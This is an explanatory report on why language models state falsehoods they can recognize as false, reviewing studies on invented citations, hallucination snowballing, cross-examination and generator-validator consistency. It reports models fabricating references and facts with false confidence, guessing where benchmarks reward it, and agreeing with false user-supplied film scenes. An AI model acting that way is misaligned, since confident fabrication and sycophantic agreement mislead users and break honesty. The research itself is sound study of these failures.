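# Gaps between what language models generate and what they can recognize as false

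## What does it mean for a model to state what it can recognize as false?

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce a false statement that the same model rejects when asked about it separately. Suppose a user asks a model for five works on data storage, and the list includes *Storage Security: Protecting Sanitized Data Attestation*. The user finds no trace of it and asks the same model in a new conversation whether it exists, and the model answers that it does not.

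The exchange is an illustration, but a model did invent that title. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to list a thousand works on computer science topics, and a web search found no match for 46.8% of them. They then questioned GPT-4 about its titles in separate sessions. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found that newer models still fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of citations, depending on the model, the field and the wording of the request.

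A confabulation is a specific, plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Most papers call it a hallucination. Clinicians use "confabulation" for the false accounts that some patients give, with no intent to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" more narrowly, only for confident errors that persist however one rephrases the question.

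### One model as generator and verifier

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and usually a random draw weighted by those probabilities picks the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

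*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" to illustrate how errors arise. A trained model will continue with correct spelling and a well-formed date, because many sentences share those patterns. But if this birthday never occurred in the training text, the model spreads probability over many dates, and sampling still picks one. The reader sees a precise date but not how widely the probability was spread. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for this birthday, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn.

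A model's context is the text it reads at each step, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written in that conversation. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. In a fresh context, the same weights process the book title as something the user brought up, without the model's earlier answer, and this can change the model's verdict. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a finding by Tsui that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct identical errors that arrive as outside input.

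Training has two main stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Developers often also try to reduce confabulation at this stage.

A language model acts as a generator when a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and it has to produce the answer, and as a verifier when the user asks "Is Paris the capital of France?" and it has to judge an answer already given. The same weights do both. No separate component checks the output as the model generates it; a check happens only if the prompt calls for one or the model writes out reasoning that includes one. So when a model recommends a book and then denies that the book exists, the same weights have produced different judgments in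 response to different questions. The denial does not mean that the model was withholding it when it made the recommendation.

### Having the answer, rejecting a falsehood, registering ignorance

People who say that a model "knew" its statement was false may mean that it had the true answer, that it could tell the answer it gave was false, or that it could recognize its own ignorance. Humans often meet some of these conditions but not others. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still be sure that it isn't Sydney, while someone else will confidently say Sydney.

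A verifier can also reject a false book or dissertation title without having the true one. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles are wrong. A verifier that has only the year of the dissertation, 2001, can reject all three answers. A verifier that had a complete list of MIT dissertations could reject Llama's title because it is not on the list.

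Recognizing a fabrication does not by itself prove that the model had the answer, especially when the answer is a date. Knowing that the birthday falls in autumn is enough to rule out all three of DeepSeek-V3's guesses. Even a verifier with no information about the birthday will be right about 364 of the 365 possible dates if it rejects them all.

Agrawal and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their experiment. They reasoned that if a model can identify its own inventions, the problem may lie in how it generates text rather than in its training or what it has stored. This inference is doubtful, because a model can recognize a title as unfamiliar even when it has stored no real title to offer instead. And if a model lists five works when it can retrieve only three real ones, training either instilled that habit or failed to remove it.

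Recognizing that it does not know an answer is a further ability for a model. The prompt about Kalai's birthday asked for a date only if the model knew it, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a date each time. The dominant way of evaluating models misses this kind of failure because, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out, it does not distinguish wrong answers given with high confidence from wrong answers given with suitable doubt. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that confident error and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, but only four had done so in their own work.

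A model can also endorse a falsehood that it is able to recognize. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), researchers had models write lies about films and then presented those lies to the same models as a user's own memories of the film. For many films, including classics, Gemini and DeepSeek agreed that the scene was there and explained at length why it was so memorable. Many of these were lies that the same model had identified as untrue in a separate check. Claude agreed in very few cases. Whether a model "can recognize" a falsehood thus depends on how the claim is presented, so an experiment has to specify the presentation.

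### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for why models confabulate is that their weights do not hold the relevant fact. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times, whereas a private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Models also often confabulate references such as book titles, but authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so scarcity alone should not explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

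Another explanation is recall failure, in which the weights hold the fact but the question does not bring it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that may correctly say Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. They show the model the original passage up to the answer, and count the fact as encoded if the model supplies the answer in more than half of gradable attempts. A wrong answer to an ordinary question about an encoded fact is a recall failure. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish errors a model makes without the required knowledge from errors it makes despite having it. They found the second kind across models and datasets.

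The remaining explanation, a misdirected objective, concerns what a model does when it is unsure, whatever the reason. An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one rewards guessing. A student with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that most influential benchmarks score models this way, and developers select and tune their models by those scores. If the examiner deducts a point for each error, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", becomes the better policy. On this view, confabulation is avoidable even when a model doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this work for a general audience, makes that claim explicitly, because models can abstain when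 uncertain.

The explanations lead to different expectations for four simple tests.

| Explanation | Check in a fresh context | Multiple-choice question | More thinking time | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Rejects a false answer if it is unfamiliar or clashes with other knowledge; cannot reliably confirm the true one | Near chance, unless the wrong options are easy to eliminate | Little gain, unless the answer follows from other facts | No additional correct answers; fewer errors only if the model can tell that it lacks the fact |
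| Recall failure | Often rejects the false answer and accepts the true one | Well above chance | Recovers some of the answers | May lead to abstention, but does not bring the fact back |
| Misdirected objective | Rejects many answers that were guesses | Picks an option sooner than abstain; the score depends on what the model has encoded | Guessing continues for as long as it pays | More abstention, mainly on questions that the model would have got wrong |

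We learn the least from a rejection in a fresh context, since it is consistent with every row of the table. We learn more if the model also accepts the true answer, provided that it does not accept everything. Multiple-choice questions better distinguish missing knowledge from recall failure. With four options, a model that lacks the fact should be right about 25% of the time. Obviously wrong options raise that figure, so the test depends on having plausible ones.

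Thinking time here means text that the model generates for itself before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines two possible reasons why this helps even with facts that require no reasoning: the extra tokens give the model room for more computation, and related facts that come up along the way may make the wanted fact easier to retrieve. Neither would supply a fact missing from the weights, although a model can occasionally infer such a fact from others.

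In the penalty test, the penalty may make a model more cautious in general, so that it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate. Its abstentions indicate that it can detect gaps in its knowledge only if they fall mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly.

No behavioural test can show conclusively that a model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in many equivalent forms and treat the knowledge as accessible if any form elicits the right answer. Trying more forms can only move questions from "never right" to "sometimes right", so the share of facts that look out of reach is an upper bound on the share that are.

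More than one of these explanations can be true. A model's error about a single fact cannot come from both missing knowledge and recall failure, but a list of a hundred false birthdays may well contain cases of each. The objective affects all hundred, because it influences whether an unsure model outputs a date or "I don't know". It cannot explain the errors by itself, because a model that always retrieved the right date would not need to guess.

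### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges answers it is given. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts these gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. The invented book title is an example of a factual gap, which is a difference between recalling something and recognizing it, as when a person cannot think of a name but picks it out of a list.

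Factoring is an example of a computational gap. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are inherently much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. Whether every quickly checkable problem is also quickly solvable is an open question, known as P versus NP. A reader who recognizes great prose but can't write it has an aesthetic gap. A model may likewise prefer a stronger model's story to its own without being able to match it, and there is no answer key for such judgments.

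Results about one of these gaps may not carry over to the others. A model checking arithmetic can follow a procedure that works even for numbers it has never encountered. It has no comparable procedure for checking the title of a dissertation. Without a search tool, it can draw only on what its weights hold, which is also all it had when it generated the title.

### Scoring a verifier

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a verifier that labels every claim true has 90% accuracy but detects none of the 10 false ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones. This verifier gets 100% on the true claims and 0% on the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level of chance.

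A verifier that accepts 81 of the 90 true claims and rejects 8 of the 10 false ones has a plain accuracy of 89%, slightly below the 90% of a verifier that accepts every claim. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, the average of its accuracy on true claims (90%) and on false ones (80%). Affirmation bias, a verifier's tendency to accept claims, is its accuracy on true claims minus its accuracy on false ones. This is 10 percentage points for the first verifier and 100 for the one that accepts every claim. A negative value indicates a tendency to reject claims.

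Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. Agrawal and colleagues asked a model ten times whether a title existed and used the share of yes answers as the score. The usual measure for scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A verifier can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept far too many answers if the cut-off between yes and no is too low.

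Generation and verification have different chance levels, so subtracting one accuracy from the other can give a misleading gap. A model with no relevant knowledge will get almost no open questions right, but it can reach a balanced accuracy of 50% by answering yes or no at random, which would produce a gap of nearly 50 points. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by weighting the verifier's accuracy by the shares of true and false claims, then subtracting the accuracy it could get by always giving the more likely verdict. When 10% of claims are false, they subtract 0.9, so a verifier is useful only if its weighted accuracy is above 0.9.

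## Do models reject their own fabrications when asked again in a fresh context?

In the most direct test, from 2023, three models rejected between 37% and 97% of their own false claims, depending on the model and the kind of claim. Most other evidence also concerns models from 2022 and 2023. Researchers have since repeated parts of the work with newer models, including one small reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers).

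### Asking a model for the probability that an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had four language models from the AI company Anthropic answer questions and then grade their own answers. The largest had 52 billion weights, and almost all the experiments used models straight from pretraining. If a model answered "George Washington" when asked who was the first president of the United States, a new prompt in a fresh context repeated the question, gave George Washington as the "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True). The new prompt didn't identify the answer as the model's own.

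On tasks including trivia, arithmetic and short computer programs, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification was improving faster than generation. Without examples in the prompt, however, the models typically gave a P(True) close to 50%. Adding twenty graded examples mainly made the probabilities better match how often the answers were correct, and improved AUROC less. Even without the examples, the models could rank their answers to some extent, but 50% was a poor threshold for separating true from false.

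Performance improved further when the prompt also listed five answers that the model had generated to the same question. In one example, the model has to judge whether "James Monroe" is the correct answer to a question about the third president, after seeing the list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. The rival names and the repeated one give some indication of how widely the model spread its probability, which a single answer does not. The list helped on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions, perhaps because two long answers are rarely the same.

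Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong. They had expected a model to have particular trouble judging its own answers, because it generates answers to which it already assigns a high probability, and they cited the finding as evidence. But the smaller models' answers were easier for every model to sort, including the small ones, so the simpler explanation is that weaker models make more obvious mistakes.

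The models also had trouble rejecting all the options in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option, and even the largest model chose it too rarely.

### How an early "yes" or "no" leads to a false explanation

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied the false claims that a model makes in support of a wrong answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

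- **Primes.** Is a given number prime? The numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always yes.
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The correct answer is always no.
- **Flights.** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The correct answer is always no.

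This design means a model can defend a wrong answer only with a specific falsehood: a factor the number does not have, a senator who did not attend the college, or a flight that is not on the list.

GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.40% of the time, following people's tendency to answer before explaining. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes a series of steps, and the model has written out none of them when it produces the first word. That word stays in the context, and the coherent way to continue is with an explanation that supports it. If the word is wrong, the explanation will be false too. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. They suspect that training encourages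 it, because finished texts rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction.

The study supports its point about computation with a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal. In a single step, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that split into many small computations done in parallel. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, finding connections in a network and testing for primes are not such problems. However, the theorem applies only when these problems are hard enough, and the study does not establish that twelve flights or a four-digit number make them so. The theorem also does not cover the questions about senators, where the difficulty lies in searching memory.

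In one published example, GPT-4 was asked whether 9,791 is prime. It answered that the number is not prime and can be factored into 13 × 751. In fact, 9,791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9,763. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract the proposed factors from such answers. (They checked 30 of these extractions by hand and found no errors.) In a new session, they asked GPT-4 whether 9,791 is divisible by 13 and told it to reply only yes or no. It replied no, and it gave the same reply for 751, though either reply alone is enough to refute the factorization.

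The table gives the number of wrong answers in each set of 500, followed by the share of those cases in which the model later rejected its own supporting claim.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 410 wrong, 96.6% rejected | 339 wrong, 36.9% rejected | 153 wrong, 68.6% rejected | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 442 wrong, 94.3% rejected | 374 wrong, 92.5% rejected | 435 wrong, 74.3% rejected | 87% |
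| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 487 wrong, 97.3% rejected | 248 wrong, 86.7% rejected | 265 wrong, 97.0% rejected | 94% |

The averages give each set equal weight and hide a good deal of variation, above all for GPT-3.5. (One entry is doubtful: the paper gives GPT-3.5's senator result as 98 of 153, which is 64.1% and not 68.6%.)

If the early verdict causes the errors, delaying it should reduce them. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-3.5's average error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. This is the study's best evidence for its explanation, since the weights and questions stayed the same. LLaMA2-70B-chat's error rate stayed at 67%. When GPT-4 still made an error, it rejected the false step afterwards in 55 of 58 cases.

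The improvement also did not hold when the researchers combined three problems into one question, for instance by asking which of three states had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 60% of these questions and GPT-4 on 57%, and the models again committed to an answer too early.

Changing how the model picks tokens had little effect on average error rates. The main experiment always used the most probable token. Drawing tokens at random instead, at two levels of randomness, changed average error rates by at most four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going and so might retain one that does not already contain the wrong answer. They could run it only on LLaMA2-70B-chat. With ten candidates, errors on primes fell from 50% to 35%, errors on senators rose from 53%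 to 73%, and the average did not change.

### A verifier that always says no

The study does not report how often the models rejected true claims. This is a serious omission because the correct answer to the decisive check was always no, so a verifier that answered no to everything would score 100%.

In the spring of 2023, GPT-3.5 labeled 339 of the 500 primes as not prime, and it rejected its own factors in 37% of those cases. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, a newer version labeled 473 as not prime and rejected its factors in 99% of cases. It may have become better at checking division and worse at recognizing primes, but a greater tendency to answer "no" could also explain both changes. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2024, answering "no" for 494 of the 500 primes and then rejecting its factors in 97% of cases. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would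 have needed to include some numbers that are not prime and some correct factors.

A general tendency to answer "no" explains the flight and senator results less easily, because the wrong answer there was "yes" and the model had to switch from accepting a claim to rejecting it. The wording of the check could still have favoured a "no". For the senators, the researchers also asked whether the person had represented the state, which was sometimes true. GPT-4 correctly confirmed, for example, that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, and then denied that his alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. A count of such confirmations would have been a useful control, but the paper gives only individual examples.

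Most of the evidence also concerns computation rather than memory. The model can check an invented flight just by looking for it in a list given in the question, and it can check a factor with one division. High rejection rates on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize a false birthday or book title.

The senator questions come closer to testing factual memory, but they also require a search. Answering the original question means going through a state's senators and their colleges, whereas the check names one person. GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims about senators, its lowest rate on the three sets. In its original answer about Hale, it correctly gave his college as Bowdoin, then added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. So the model had already retrieved the true fact, and the invented law school attendance reconciled that fact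 with the "yes" at the start of the answer.

Asking again in a fresh context did not always lead the model to reject its fabrication. GPT-4 also named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth, and when asked separately, it confirmed that he had and gave a graduation year. Smith never attended Dartmouth. A separate body of research studies such failures of self-recognition.

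### Invented titles and their authors

Agrawal and colleagues tested factual memory more directly, and they scored real titles alongside invented ones, a control that the snowballing study lacks. They had GPT-4, GPT-3, ChatGPT (the same GPT-3.5 model) and three sizes of Llama 2 list a thousand titles each. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the web search on at least 99.

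The researchers then asked each model directly, in three wordings, whether each of its titles exists. They also asked indirectly, in three independent sessions, who wrote each one. In a further prompt, the model estimated how far the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. In one example from the paper, a model answers "yes" to the direct question about *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey*, but names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

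For GPT-4, the best direct wording reached an AUROC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878, so scores from either method ranked a real title above an invented one almost nine times in ten. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama model. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, though neither method alone was effective for the smallest Llama.

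A model can score well on the indirect question without rejecting its fabrication. In each session it may invent a list of authors for a book that does not exist, and only a comparison between sessions exposes the problem. The direct question does test for rejection, and GPT-4's result on it is the strongest evidence from this period that a model can recognize its own factual inventions.

GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented title can pass the consistency test this way if it closely resembles a famous one. A real but obscure title can fail because the model may recognize it without being able to name who wrote it.

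A citation's style may also reveal that it is fabricated. Naser trained a simple classifier to identify fabricated citations from features of the text alone, without a database or the model's memory. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on citations from a model excluded from its training data. The two studies used different models and topics, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they are close enough to raise the possibility that GPT-4 was partly responding to generic-sounding titles.

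*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) says the experiment suggests that models have enough information to avoid hallucination but do not use it during generation. This is true only in the sense that a model could use the check to remove doubtful titles from its list.

Consistency is still a useful sign that a reference from a newer model is real. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the works that a model cited at least twice in response to the same prompt were real. Yet *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports more than 146,932 invented references in papers from 2025 alone, based on four large research repositories.

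### Cross-examination

A model can also check a claim by questioning the model that made it. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) set up a conversation between an "examinee", which has made a factual claim, and an "examiner", which must decide whether it is correct. The two can be the same model with different instructions. The examiner asks a set of questions about the claim, then asks follow-up questions for as long as it has any, up to five rounds, and then gives a verdict. When ChatGPT played both roles, the examiner asked seven questions on average.

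In one case, the examinee had claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it replied that Roman emperors did not usually wear beards and that no known portrait shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejected the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues compared this procedure with simply asking the model, right after it made the claim, whether it was sure. They used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The table shows the results for ChatGPT questioning itself, where a majority of three runs decided the cross-examination verdict. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

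| Question set | "Are you sure?": false claims rejected / true claims accepted | Balanced accuracy | Cross-examination: false claims rejected / true claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% / 98.7% | 62% | 75.8% / 97.2% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% / 98.7% | 58% | 80.8% / 95.6% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% / 95.6% | 62% | 76.1% / 88.4% | 82% |
| PopQA | 35.7% / 88.2% | 62% | 84.0% / 85.0% | 85% |

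ChatGPT nearly always affirmed its claim when asked whether it was sure, regardless of whether the claim was true. Its affirmation bias on TriviaQA was 81 percentage points. Cross-examination reduced the bias to 15 points. It rejected about four in five false claims and still accepted most of the true ones, so an indiscriminate tendency to reject claims cannot explain the result. However, the scoring favours the method, because about 15% of ChatGPT's examinations ended without a clear verdict and the researchers counted these as rejections.

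We can't credit the whole improvement to a fresh context, because the examinee still sees its original claim during questioning and the procedure generates far more text than a single yes or no. The extra text alone could improve detection. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of its own hallucinations when it had to classify them immediately and 58.2% when it first wrote out its reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* comes closer to isolating the effect of context. It found that a model reviewed its work better in a new session than in the original one, and that a second review in the original session brought no clear improvement. But the comparison between the new session and the repeated review also involved a change of language.

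Cross-examination can catch a false claim only if the model contradicts it in another answer. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. It repeated the number under questioning, and the examiner accepted the claim. In about 80% of the cases in which the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during questioning. Wrong answers can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. GPT-3 correctly gave 2003 as the year Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United, but under questioning it gave Sporting CP as the club he joined that year, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

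The researchers also told the models to give deliberately wrong answers. ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these, compared with 76% to 84% of the errors it had made while trying to answer correctly. Some of the deliberate falsehoods were absurd, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica, so this test is easier. Rejection rates for deliberate falsehoods probably overstate how well a model will recognize its genuine mistakes.

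Later work, such as *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), uses separate questioning to correct answers as well as test them.

### Reasoning models and other newer systems

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication with a reasoning model. They gave 2,500 problems from a mathematical training dataset to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question, and the small model answered that question in isolation. The small model got the fact right in nearly 70% of these cases.

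A model can't do well on this test by always saying no, because it has to produce the right answer. The 70% figure depends somewhat on the judge. For the Instruct model, the published breakdown works out to 68% of wrong answers with the original judge and 59% with a different one.

A more basic problem is that a correct second answer does not prove that the context caused the first error. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of step right 80% of the time, whatever the context. If researchers collect only its errors and ask again, it will get about 80% of them right by chance. They could rule this out by also having the model repeat the step in its original context and comparing the results, but the procedure that Hu and colleagues describe does not include this. Hu and colleagues do offer separate evidence that context can interfere. When they added irrelevant conditions to a set of school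 maths problems, the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 81.5%.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests the effect of false context on a wider range of models. It gave 18 models science and programming questions, each with a relevant statement that was either true or false. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 dropped from 61.6% to 44.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.5% to 46.4%. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable to being misled by false statements in their context, as happens in snowballing. But the researchers supplied these statements, and they did not ask the models to judge them in a separate session.

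None of these studies tests a leading reasoning model on the questions about primes, senators and flights, so the rates of 67%, 87% and 94% describe three models from 2023. A reasoning model is less likely to commit to an answer in its first word, which should prevent many errors of this kind. But its reasoning is still part of the context, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that when such a model reflects on an earlier false claim, the reflection can reinforce it.

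## How often do models contradict their own answers, and when is it a real contradiction?

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "What is 7+8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's answer conflicts with its later verdict on that answer. Their measure covers both right and wrong answers, whereas the snowballing study looked only at wrong ones. It needs no answer key because it compares the model's answers only with the model's own verdicts.

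Four models of that time were consistent in 60% to 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some mismatches are not real contradictions, because they arise when the model fails at the task or guesses. Later measures that use probabilities may also show a mismatch when a model seldom produces an answer that it readily accepts, because the wording is rare or other answers are just as good.

### Scoring agreement

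Each test asks a model for an answer (the generator query), then asks the same model whether that answer is correct (the validator query). The share of its own answers that the model accepts is a flawed measure of consistency, because a model that accepts every answer would score 100%.

Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways. On some tasks, they ask the model for both correct and incorrect answers, then pick one at random for it to check. The model is consistent if it accepts an answer it wrote as correct or rejects one it wrote as incorrect, so a model that always says yes scores about 50%. On the other tasks, the model checks by choosing between two options in random order. Asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, a model might write "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. It is consistent if it later picks Walter.

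The table gives the percentage of consistent cases on the six tasks.

| Task | What the model writes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or wrong answer to an addition or subtraction | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Planned arithmetic | A change to one number in 4×19 + 3×11 that does or does not bring the total to 52 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
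| Conflicting instructions | A text that fits an assigned persona, although the task conflicts with it | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | A correct and a misleading answer | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style | A rewrite that is, for example, more humorous than the original | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

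(The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to all of them.)

GPT-4's average is only about halfway between chance and full consistency. But its lowest score, on conflicting instructions, has little to do with contradictory beliefs. In one example, a model is told to write as a gun control advocate about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It writes that the right to bear arms is critical, and later attributes this text to an advocate of the Second Amendment. The attribution is sensible, and the mismatch arises because the model followed the task but ignored the persona when writing.

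The trivia scores, by contrast, may overstate the model's consistency. The verifier only has to pick one of the model's answers over a decoy that the model also wrote, which it can do even if it would label both as wrong when asked about each separately.

Another problem is that models are bad at giving wrong answers on request. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question was negated, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" If a model is asked for a wrong answer but gives a right one, and then correctly accepts that answer as right, the consistency score counts this as a mismatch.

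### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the mismatches. They collected answers and verdicts from Alpaca-30B, an open model, and fine-tuned it on only the pairs that agreed. They repeated this for three rounds, without an answer key. Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%, while training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left it at 63.4%. The 65.1% starting figure is higher than the one in the table because the model now wrote out its working on the arithmetic tasks.

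The improvement carried over to new material. A model trained on one set of trivia questions was 86.1% consistent on a different set, compared with 71.4% for the original model. Consistency also rose for writing styles absent from the training data.

Accuracy improved less evenly. The quality score for texts written under conflicting instructions doubled, from 41.8% to 83.7%. On trivia, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of answers that matched the reference rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, so the model had learned to confirm its answers, including many wrong ones.

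Li and colleagues suggest that filtering for agreement selects better training data when the generator and the verifier have different strengths. When one is clearly stronger, the pairs they agree on mostly reflect its performance, so training helps only the weaker one. On trivia, the verifier improved by about four points and the generator hardly improved. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency rose, but accuracy was sometimes lower than with ordinary self-training, perhaps because too many of the agreed pairs were wrong.

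### Rates for newer models

Newer models vary widely. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they asked whether the result was an example. The verdict conflicted with the original request in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o, but in only 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 4.5%. (The published scores are twice these rates, so that 1 represents chance.)

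*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports twelve tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models accepted their own examples of a concept 94% of the time and their own lists of its properties 89% of the time. In a harder test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 77% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only about 30%. Random guessing would give 20%. The samples are small, and some failures may have occurred because the rewritten question still contained a correct option.

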